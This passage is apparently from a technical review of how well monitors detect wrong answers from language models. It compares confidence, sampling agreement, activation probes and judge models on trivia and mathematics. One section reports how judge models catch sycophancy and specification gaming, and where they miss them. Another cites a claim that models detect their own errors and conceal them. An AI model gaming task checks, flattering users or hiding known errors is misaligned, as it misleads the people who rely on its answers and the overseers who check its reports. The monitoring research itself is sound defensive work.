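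Across seven measures and all the Qwen and Llama models, two signals based on agreement, Deg and EigV, performed best, followed by the probability of the whole answer. Both use a second model to score how closely each pair of sampled answers agrees in meaning. Deg averages these scores, and EigV uses them to estimate how many different meanings the samples contain. Like all signals based on agreement, they miss errors that the monitored model repeats in every sample.

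Ou and colleagues also noticed that self-assessment methods, such as stated confidence and P(True), varied less between datasets. They conjecture that asking the model for an additional judgement makes the estimate more robust. Their figures support this only weakly.

A signal can also be steady across tasks because it stays near 0.5, which is no better than chance. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, stated confidence scores 0.52 and 0.47. The self-assessment methods also seem to have judged a different set of answers. When Qwen3-4B's GSM8K answers are accepted in order of P(True), the published figures imply that 38% of the accepted answers are right, averaged over all cut-offs. That would be impossible if only 4% of all answers were right, because even a perfect ranking would then average 17%.

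### Confidence before and after solving

The two ways of failing are clearer in far stronger models. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chance of solving each problem, solve it, and then estimate the chance that their answer was right. The problems were 750 questions from TriviaQA, 500 from a mathematics forum and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model and task | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
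|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The confidence Claude states after solving a problem ranks its answers equally well on trivia and logic, with an AUROC of 0.70 on both, but its calibration error is 0.08 on trivia and 0.47 on logic. GPT-5.4's confidence ranks answers better on mathematics than on trivia, although it is less well calibrated on mathematics.

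Solving the problem first makes little difference on trivia, but it raises Claude's score on mathematics from chance level to 0.79. On logic, it improves GPT-5.4's calibration but worsens Claude's. Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can produce false certainty.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the set-up. Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which could cut off a long solution, and did not mention the limit when asking about confidence beforehand.

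A model may also start solving a problem before it states its confidence, and this is hard to rule out. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On the competition problems in MATH, models trained to reason often worked out the solution before replying yes or no. Kale prompted models not to do this, but a prompt cannot guarantee that they comply.

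Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own confidence, sampled 20 times, with the average confidence of all the models. The average predicted the model's success better in six of seven comparisons. The confidence a model states before solving a question therefore seems to reflect mostly how hard the question looks to language models in general. That can help on any task where questions that look hard are hard, but it is little help in predicting what a particular model will get wrong.

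A change of subject can make stated confidence less reliable even within fact recall. When Kale translated the problems into Marathi, calibration changed only slightly. On 201 new questions about local events in Marathi-language news, the calibration error of confidence stated before answering rose to 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for Claude, and the AUROC fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The local questions also differed from TriviaQA in other ways, so local knowledge may not fully explain these results.

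### Judge models

A judge model needs only a prompt, and can in principle read any kind of answer. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 3,010 responses, half of which showed some misbehaviour. The benchmark covers safety violations (such as insecure code), sycophancy (such as adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is checked). Most of this misbehaviour is different from giving a wrong answer. Sycophancy comes closest, because every misbehaving response in that category also gives a wrong answer.

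The judges answer yes or no, which makes it possible to separate ranking from scale. If ties count as half, the AUROC of a yes/no monitor is

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

Each cell below gives the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC that follows from them.

| Judge | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
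| GPT-4o mini | 49%, 29%, 0.61 | 29%, 25%, 0.73 | 18%, 50%, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47%, 0.76 | 33%, 21%, 0.73 | 10%, 65%, 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 40%, 0.77 | 24%, 18%, 0.79 | 21%, 55%, 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52%, 0.67 | 49%, 14%, 0.69 | 38%, 47%, 0.58 |

DeepSeek-V3 misses 1% of safety violations and 33% of sycophancy cases, but its AUROC is nearly the same on both, so the main difference is that it flags sycophancy less readily. On specification gaming it flags far too much, and it is also worse at ranking bad outputs above good ones. The kind of task also matters within a category. Qwen3-4B missed 59% of the safety violations in code and 17% of those in ordinary answers.

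The prompt can also shift a judge's scale. When Yang and colleagues required judges to quote evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy, and tested it on specification gaming, which the training had not covered. The miss rate fell from 59% to zero on insecure code, which the training had covered, but rose from 49% to 70% on specification gaming in code.

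Training made the judge flag less often but barely improved its ability to detect the unseen misbehaviour. False alarms on the same test fell from 35% to 7%. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.62, so the judge's ranking did not get worse. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

Narrower training data had more extreme effects. After training on insecure code alone, Qwen3-4B missed 86% of the specification gaming in code. After training on sycophantic answers to questions, it missed only 7% but flagged 89% of the harmless responses. Both versions did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52.

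### Cues in the model's reasoning

Moran and Whiting trained a much simpler text classifier. A model wrote some reasoning while deciding whether it could answer a question, and the classifier counted surface features of the question and the reasoning, such as hedging words, self-corrections, digits and length. A logistic regression then used these counts to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

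The classifier's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.77 on new questions from the benchmark it was trained on. It also transferred between two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and the harder Omni-MATH, with an AUROC of 0.64 in one direction and 0.68 in the other. When it was transferred between calculation and recall tasks, its AUROC was close to 0.50, which is chance level.

The fitted weights suggest a reason. When the model reasoned at length about whether it could solve a problem, it was more likely to fail on mathematics, but the length of that reasoning barely predicted failure on recall. A developer could use length as a risk score without training anything, but would have the same problem, because length stops being a useful predictor when the task changes from mathematics to recall.

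## Which signals reveal a wrong fact?

Most monitors can detect when a model has found little about the subject of a question and is guessing. They do much worse when the model recalls something real about the subject and wrongly gives it as the answer. A trivia benchmark counts both as errors, so a monitor's AUROC on it averages over an easy problem and a hard one.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

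Language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's activations, first with attention, which copies information from one token to another, and then with a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's activations, so any information it has stored about the subject must reach that token.

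Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this route in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts, all of which it completed correctly.

Recall begins with enrichment, in which MLPs in the early layers add attributes to the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues translated the activations at that token into words, "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", among others. In the later layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words were related to the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

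Attention then carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token. Blocking this step lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.

In the extraction step, in higher layers, the last token takes the matching attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Much of the selection happens in this step, since just before it the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words at the subject token.

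### Where recall breaks down

Because Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, their experiments do not show which step fails when a model is wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues studied wrong answers in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024). They translated the MLP outputs at the subject token into words. They attributed an error to extraction if the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and to enrichment otherwise.

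Extraction errors made up 78% of Llama-2 7B's errors and 70% of Pythia 6.9B's, but only 33% of GPT-J's. The test is lenient, since the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 words. The translation into words is also only approximate in early layers. In extraction errors, the subject was usually associated more strongly with the wrong answer than with the right one, while in enrichment errors it was only weakly associated with both.

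The relation can also mislead. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) that respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. When a model is asked which country a city is in, such heads would make country names in general more likely. The model can then name a country even if it has retrieved nothing about the city, and its guess will look like a proper answer.

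In strong models, missing knowledge seems to cause only a minority of wrong facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. It then tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage and in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them reliably unless they could reason first. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model's top answer is wrong, the right answer is often among its low-probability outputs. A monitor that detects only missing knowledge may therefore become less useful as models improve.

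### False answers built on real associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by whether they depend on what the model has stored about the subject. If a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it makes an associated error, because it is using a real association between Obama and a city where he lived and worked. If it writes that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably produced a plausible city, which is an unassociated error.

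To separate associated errors from unassociated ones, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the model's distribution over next words changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. On 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors were 16% of all errors.

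Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall. Their activations at the subject token were about as strong as those for correct answers, whereas those for unassociated errors were up to 5% weaker. By layer 25, the last-token activations of unassociated errors had formed their own cluster because little information about the particular person had reached them, while those of associated errors were scattered among the correct answers. On a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly separate ones, unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers and associated errors scored 0.002.

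The table gives the AUROC of six signals for separating each type of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B. Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each error type, on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
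| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Results were similar for Mistral 7B, where the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only incidentally whether the answer is true. So a probe trained on ordinary trivia errors could be detecting failed recall rather than false answers.

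Some of the overlap comes from how the errors were sorted. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so it is unsurprising that a probe on attention to the subject does badly. The results for the subject token are better evidence, since the sorting did not use those activations directly. 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations carry some information about truth or something correlated with it. The prompts also cover only family relations and birth dates, a narrow part of fact recall.

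A monitor can do worse on one set of trivia questions than on another simply because the first asks about more famous people, which changes the mix of errors. When the correct answers stay the same, a signal's AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each type of error, weighted by how common each type is. Answer probability has an AUROC of 0.49 on associated errors, which are 16% of all errors, and 0.86 on the rest, so its overall AUROC is about 0.80. Associated errors made up about 29% of the errors about the most popular people, but only about 1% of those about the least popular. At 29%, the overall AUROC would fall to 0.75 if the AUROC on each type stayed the same.

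Cheang and colleagues also tried training Llama to refuse when it would otherwise be wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to associated errors only to 33%.

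### Errors that repeat across samples

Sampling is another way to sort errors, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and counted how often the right answer, the most common wrong answer and other answers appeared. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations of a single answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs over their four models.

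| Pattern | What the 30 samples contain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | A refusal at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | The right answer at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | The right answer and a wrong one at least five times each, at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
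| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

These scores measure how well a probe separates one pattern from all the others, not how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The probe may confuse consistently incorrect answers with consistently correct ones, as the work on associated errors would suggest, or with competing answers, but we can't tell which from the scores.

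Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests that consistent errors leave some trace. They used their ordinary correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question. For Mistral-7b-instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, with substantial gains even where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one. Choosing among answers to the same question is easier than a monitor's usual job, because differences in difficulty between questions don't matter. It also doesn't help when the right answer never appears.

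*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, calling an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing as that answer. One example is a model that always names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. The same mistake appears on many websites, where the model may have learned it.

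Tan and colleagues counted these errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, using Qwen 2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors a monitor has to catch as models grow.

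They then tested monitors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all four models and both datasets.

| Monitor | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
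| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Among monitors that need no training, semantic entropy does best on inconsistent errors and worst on self-consistent ones. Its definition almost guarantees this, because an error that the model repeats every time has the lowest possible entropy.

Probes do better here than on associated errors, where the best scored 0.69. The two kinds of error only partly overlap. Agreement between samples still had an AUROC of 0.62 on associated errors, so the model cannot have repeated all of them every time. TriviaQA and SciQ questions also vary more than prompts about parents and birthdays, which may give a probe other clues, such as how hard a question looks. Tan and colleagues trained separate probes for self-consistent errors, and a single probe trained on an ordinary mixture might do worse on them.

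Several other studies find that consistent or confident answers are hard to check:

- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. It scored 0.58, and probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92.
- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Self-consistency scored 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the model's final distribution over words did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, so the way the last few percent of probability are spread still carries some information.
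- Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I’m Wrong*, found questions that a model can consistently answer correctly, but that it gets wrong with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt.

The problem also affects more capable models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Even when more than 80% of its sampled answers to a question agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time.

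### Asking a second model

The remedy that Tan and colleagues tested relies on different models making different mistakes. On TriviaQA, other models repeated only 5% to 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, and on SciQ 13% to 29%. So they gave each question and answer to a second model, the verifier, trained a probe on the verifier's activations, and combined the two probes' risk scores:

$$\text{risk} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

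They chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data, but setting it to 0.5 also gave significant gains. The combined score did better on self-consistent errors for every model and dataset, even when the probes were trained on the other dataset.

The choice of verifier mattered a lot. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same series raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.866 to 0.871. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.883, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.951. Much of the last gain could come from the larger model's ability to answer more of the questions correctly. A developer who can run the 70B model on every question might prefer to have it answer them. The small Llama model's result is more interesting, because that model probably answers fewer questions correctly than the one it is checking, yet it still improves error detection.

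### What a model's own activations add

Reading a model's activations is worthwhile only if they contain information a developer can't get more easily. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, added activations to a strong monitor that already combined the question, the answer's text, its token probabilities and the agreement between samples. When the models had to recall identifiers from public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack techniques, adding activations raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06, respectively.

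The recall task counted a response as wrong only if it contained an identifier that does not exist. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. A real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct, so the result provides little evidence about the hard errors, where a model gives a real name that belongs to something else.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, asked whether a model's mistakes are easier to detect from its own activations than from another model's. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two sets of math problems (MATH and the newer, grade-school GSM1K).

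For each target model, researchers trained one probe on the target's own activations and others on the activations of the remaining models reading the same question. Each probe predicted whether the target would answer correctly, using activations at the last token of the question, before any model had written an answer.

On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that reads Gemma's activations can therefore predict Llama's success quite well just by predicting Gemma's.

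They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with both linear probes and small neural networks. The advantage was near zero in the early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew after that. This fits the order of the recall steps, since stored information about the subject takes several layers to reach the last token.

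Ashuach and colleagues report that a model's own probe has an advantage of about 5% on facts. This appears to be the share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe closes. The gain in AUROC is smaller. When they added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside model, the AUROC gains for the original three models, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap. This implies AUROCs of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own, both too close to chance for a developer to rely on.

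The test is also harder for the outside probes because they have learned to use signs of their own model's success, and on these questions the target always fails when that model succeeds. The advantage is still evidence that each model's activations contain information specific to that model, since otherwise the outside probes would not be misled. But it is a poor measure of how much that information would help a monitor.

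On mathematics, probes on the target's own activations had no advantage over outside probes, even where the models disagreed. On MATH, the difference was close to zero at every depth, and on GSM1K the outside probes usually did better. The GSM1K result is less certain because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can detect.

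That conclusion holds only for predictions made before the model starts solving. A model can retrieve the answer to a factual question by the question's last token, but it does most of the work on a mathematical problem later, in the written steps. Orgad and colleagues' probes for Mistral-7b-instruct scored lower at the end of the question than at the exact answer, by 0.09 on TriviaQA and by 0.20 on arithmetic. A model's activations may well contain private information about its mathematical errors, but a probe applied only at the end of the question would miss it.

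These results suggest why a monitor that reads only the question has trouble when it moves from facts to mathematics. Part of what it learned on facts is specific to how this model recalls them, and there is no sign of anything similar at the end of a mathematical question. The rest seems to depend largely on which names and topics the question mentions. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the result. On TriviaQA, the new probes kept 75% of the original probe's advantage over chance, but on GSM1K they did no better than guessing. A probe trained on mathematics has the opposite problem, because its training would not have taught it to look for signs of recall.

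The same results suggest that a developer who wants to predict which mathematical problems a closed model will fail may do about as well with probes on an open model of similar ability as with probes on the closed model itself. On factual questions, the developer would lose some information where the two models differ.

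## Which signals reveal a wrong mathematical answer?

A wrong mathematical answer often begins with an error at one step, which later steps carry through to the final answer. The errors a monitor can detect therefore depend on when it checks the solution. On school and competition problems, probes on finished solutions and signals drawn from several attempts both work well, but they often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. The best time to check also varies between models, even on the same problems.

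### A slip in the second step

A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 14 pens and divides the rest equally between 2 classes. How many pens does each class get? The answer is 23, but suppose a model writes this:

1. 5 × 12 = 60 pens
2. 60 − 14 = 44 pens left
3. 44 ÷ 2 = 22 pens for each class

Step 3 is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The table shows what each kind of monitor could pick up after each step.

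| Monitor | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | High throughout | Perhaps a dip at "44" | High again, since 22 follows from 44 |
| Self-consistency | No answers to compare | No answers to compare | Disagreement, if other attempts reach 23 |
| Stated confidence | A guess at the difficulty | Little change, unless the model rechecks | High, if the solution reads well |
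| Probe | Signs that the problem is hard for this model | Possibly signs of the slip | Signs of the slip, if they last to the end |
| Judge model | Nothing wrong yet | The slip, if the judge redoes the subtraction | The slip, between two correct lines |

Averaging can hide even a clear dip in probability. Suppose a model writes a 40-token solution with one wrong number, giving that number a probability of 0.55 and every other token 0.99. The average negative log probability is 0.025. A correct solution of the same length, with three unusual words at 0.5 each, averages 0.061, so the monitor ranks it as riskier. Using the least probable token instead gives the same ranking, because the lowest probability is 0.5 in the correct solution and 0.55 in the wrong one.

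Whether self-consistency reveals the error depends on where the extra attempts start. New attempts at the whole problem may avoid the slip and reach 23. If a developer saves computation by sampling only continuations of step 2, nearly all of them will end in 22. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar objection to stopping a model once it gives the same answer at several points in one solution. Those answers share most of their reasoning, so an error in the shared part makes them all wrong.

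### Committed and persistent failures

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a solution a monitor should read when it relies on output probabilities. The study computed ten features, such as the average and the maximum uncertainty about the next token, from the first 128 tokens of each solution, from longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and from the whole solution. A simple classifier used these features to predict failure. The study covers 20 pairs of a model and a dataset, which make 23 cases because one pair, Gemma4-31B on 500 problems from MATH, is split into four by difficulty.

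In 14 cases, some initial part of the solution predicted failure better than the whole solution did. Thoria and colleagues call these committed failures. They attribute the pattern to the model settling on a wrong approach early and then writing it out with little sign of doubt, so the later tokens dilute the early signal. In the other nine cases, which they call persistent uncertainty, prediction generally improved through the end of the solution.

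The measure of success is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor catches most failures and most of its flags are justified. A monitor that flags at random scores about the same as the failure rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH, a committed case, monitoring scored 0.19 with the first 256 tokens and 0.13 with the whole solution. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, it scored 0.76 with the first 128 tokens and 0.82 with the whole solution.

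The pattern depends on the model as well as the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B showed committed failure on GSM8K and persistent uncertainty on MATH, while GPT-OSS-20B showed the reverse. Developers would therefore have to find the best moment to check separately for each model.

I would treat the split between 14 and 9 as tentative, though.

The average gain from stopping early was only 0.013 over the committed cases, and in most of them the confidence interval includes zero. Thoria and colleagues report a positive gain in all 14 committed cases, but a case needed a positive gain to count as committed. Picking the best of several opening lengths makes such a gain likely even by chance. The "commitment point" is the opening length that works best over a whole dataset, so it does not mark where any particular solution went wrong.

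How well self-consistency works should depend on which of the two patterns a failure follows, because the method misses errors that a model repeats in every attempt. Committed failures should often repeat, while a model that stays uncertain should give different answers. But a model can also settle early on a different approach in each attempt, and self-consistency would then work well.

Thoria and colleagues checked this only on GPQA, with three models and 15 attempts per question. Agreement across attempts (self-consistency) scored about 0.78, and uncertainty within a single solution scored about 0.42. Both scores were similar for the one committed case and the two persistent ones, so self-consistency did not fail where the theory suggests it might.

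### Errors that activations reveal and the text does not

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's solutions to 100 MATH problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. Self-consistency with five samples scored 0.82, P(True) 0.72, and stated confidence 0.67. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

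This was the best result among the five models that they tested on held-out problems. The other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

The signal appears early in a solution. On a smaller set of 89 solutions, a probe scored 0.79 when it read only the first step and 0.80 when it read the whole solution. A classifier based on the words of the first step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its own errors and conceals them.

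I think this claim is too strong. After one step, there may be no error to detect, and the probe may simply recognise a problem that the model usually gets wrong. Ashuach and colleagues found that activations at the end of a mathematical question already predict whether the model will answer correctly, and that another model's activations predict this equally well. Word frequencies are also a crude way to assess a solution, so a better text monitor might close much of the gap with the probe.

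Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average risk score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the effect size they report corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The probe detects something about the individual solution, but much of its 0.95 AUROC probably comes from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

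Timing varied here too, even within one model family. The gap between the scores of right and wrong solutions was widest at the first step with Qwen2.5-3B, but grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution went on with Qwen2.5-7B.

They then tried to use the signal to correct answers, in four ways:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's "error direction" from the activations | At best 53% to 56% correct | At best 60% to 64% correct |
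| Pick the solution with the lowest risk out of 12 | 62% correct, against 75% for a majority vote | 70% correct, against 75% for a majority vote |
| Ask the model to revise its answers | 60% to 57% correct | 70% to 67% correct |
| Blend in activations from a correct solution, half and half | 65% to 0% correct | 33% to 7% correct |

Even when revision was limited to answers known to be wrong, it added only one percentage point for each model. Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. Most of these failures don't count against using the probe as a monitor, which only has to detect wrong answers.

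Picking among 12 solutions to the same problem tests the monitor's ranking directly. At least one of the 12 was correct for about 90% of the problems, yet for Qwen2.5-7B the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. On trivia, the probes of Orgad and colleagues were good at picking among answers to the same question. A high AUROC over many different problems evidently does not guarantee that a probe can choose between two solutions to one problem.

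### Checking answers along the way

Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again, so a monitor can check a solution at several points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each solution at such words and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and judge whether it was correct. They trained a small classifier, often a linear one, to predict these judgments from the activations at the end of each part.

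The table gives the AUROC for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. AIME is a high-school competition harder than most of MATH, and KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On logic problems, the GSM8K probe beat chance by only about a third as much as a probe trained on logic did, and the MATH probe by about three quarters as much. The logic probe still ranked mathematical answers fairly well, but its calibration error was between 0.17 and 0.31, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for probes trained and tested on the same mathematical dataset. A developer who used the logic probe on mathematics would therefore have to reset its threshold. The AIME results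 are the least certain because they come from only 30 problems.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested how early a probe can predict whether the next answer will be right. The AUROC rose quickly over the first tenth of the text leading up to the answer, then changed little until it rose again just before the answer. The highest accuracy they report is 79%, but about 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be almost as accurate.

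The probe was good enough to save computation. When the model stopped at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct, it wrote 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

Much larger models also show a gap between activations and text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes could read the model's final answer from its activations well before a text monitor could identify it, especially on easy recall questions. On hard science questions, the answer became readable later. The probes predict which answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Still, the result suggests that reading the activations at a point late enough for a recall question may be too early for a problem with many steps.

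### What more samples add

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how much monitors gain from repeated attempts at a question. It tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 sets of questions. Stated confidence was averaged over the attempts that gave the majority answer. The table shows the AUROC averaged over models and datasets.

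| Signal | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |

Between two and eight samples, stated confidence improved by 0.10 in mathematics, about twice as much as in the other subjects. Self-consistency improved by 0.08 to 0.09 in every subject, so it does not fit Del and colleagues' description of mathematics as the subject where uncertainty signals improve fastest. A blend of the two signals did better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight.

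AIME accounts for part of the gain in mathematics. It has only 60 problems in this study but counts as one of three mathematical datasets, and stated confidence gained 0.15 on it. Without AIME, the average gain falls to about 0.075, still larger than the gain in science or the humanities.

Self-consistency also did poorly where models' answers were most consistent. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, it scored 0.57 with two samples and 0.60 with eight.

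More samples can't remove a steady preference for a wrong answer. If a model gives one wrong answer 70% of the time, extra attempts only bring the measured agreement closer to 70%. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that such preferences explained practically all of the agreement on wrong answers for five open models on AIME and GPQA, and between 59% and 78% of it for GPT-4.1 on AIME. Agreement was still a useful but unreliable signal of whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

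### Harder problems

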